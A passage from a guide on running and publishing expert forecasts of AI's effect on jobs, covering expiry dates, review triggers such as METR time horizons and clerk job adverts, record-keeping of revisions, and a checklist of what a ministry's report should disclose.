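The 1964 forecast about office work suggests that forecasts of slower change may again be more accurate about employment. But it is only one case, and today's systems can do far more of the work than 1960s computers could. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who forecast 5 percent unemployment in 2030. Nobody can score that forecast yet, because an unchanged rate in 2026 would fit both it and a forecast that large job losses begin in 2029.

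### When to revise a forecast

Every published forecast should have a date after which officials stop using it unless someone has reviewed it. For a forecast published in spring 2027, the ministry might choose 30 September 2027, just before it sets its next training budget. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. The ministry therefore also needs triggers, which are observations that start a review before the forecast expires.

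A useful trigger specifies a measure, a threshold and the person who has to act. The trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. This is hard to check because METR's current tasks give reliable results only up to about two working days, so a team that chooses this trigger needs another test.

The ministry's triggers might look like this (all the thresholds are invented):

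| Observation | Who checks | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 80 percent horizon reaches eight hours | Forecasting team, monthly | The panel answers the capability question again |
| No model sets a new record on that measure for 12 months | Forecasting team, monthly | The panel answers the capability question again |
| Job adverts for clerks fall twice as fast as for other office staff, two quarters in a row | Labour statisticians, quarterly | The team updates its scenario probabilities and reviews course places |
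| The payroll supplier changes its automation date | Official responsible for the sector | The team recalculates its conditional tree |
| The statistics office changes its business survey | Forecasting team, when announced | A named expert decides whether the deployment question still works |

The second trigger covers a slowdown because teams easily forget to look for one. Requiring the job advert condition to be met two quarters in a row reduces false alarms. If each of five independent triggers has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 41 percent. The first response should therefore be a short review rather than a new workshop.

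After each review, the team records the old and new figures, the date, the evidence and who changed their answer. It should also record why a median moved, since the cause can be new evidence, time passing without the event, a change in the wording or a change in who answered.

Gordon and Helmer had trouble telling these causes apart. Their panel's median date for the accepted use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Between rounds, the organisers had reworded the question and shown the panel other members' views, and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that clearer wording had helped narrow the range of answers, and they were even less sure why the median had moved. If the ministry has to reword a question, it can ask a few members both versions to learn how much of the change comes from the wording.

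### A checklist for the finished report

Before publishing, the ministry's team can check that its report, or an annex to it, contains the following.

- Who took part: the number of people invited, the number who answered each round, their fields and employers, and any stake they have in the result.
- The exact questions, with definitions, resolution criteria, everything the experts had to assume and the background material they saw. If the wording changed, the report prints every version.
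- Individual answers, without names, from both the first and the last round.
- The pooling rule, when the team chose it, and the result under at least one other rule.
- Discarded scenarios, and whether the team considered each one impossible, unlikely or less useful.
- Dissent, in the dissenters' own words, with the evidence that would change their minds.
- The expiry date, the triggers, and the name of the office that will score the forecasts and keep the record of changes.

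Experts are most likely to object to the publication of their individual answers, because they may not want colleagues to recognise a forecast that turns out badly. On a panel of five with only one payroll manager, removing names may not hide which answers are hers. Before the first round, the team should tell people what it will publish, and it should let them approve the wording of their reasons. If someone still objects, the team can publish her forecast without naming her field.
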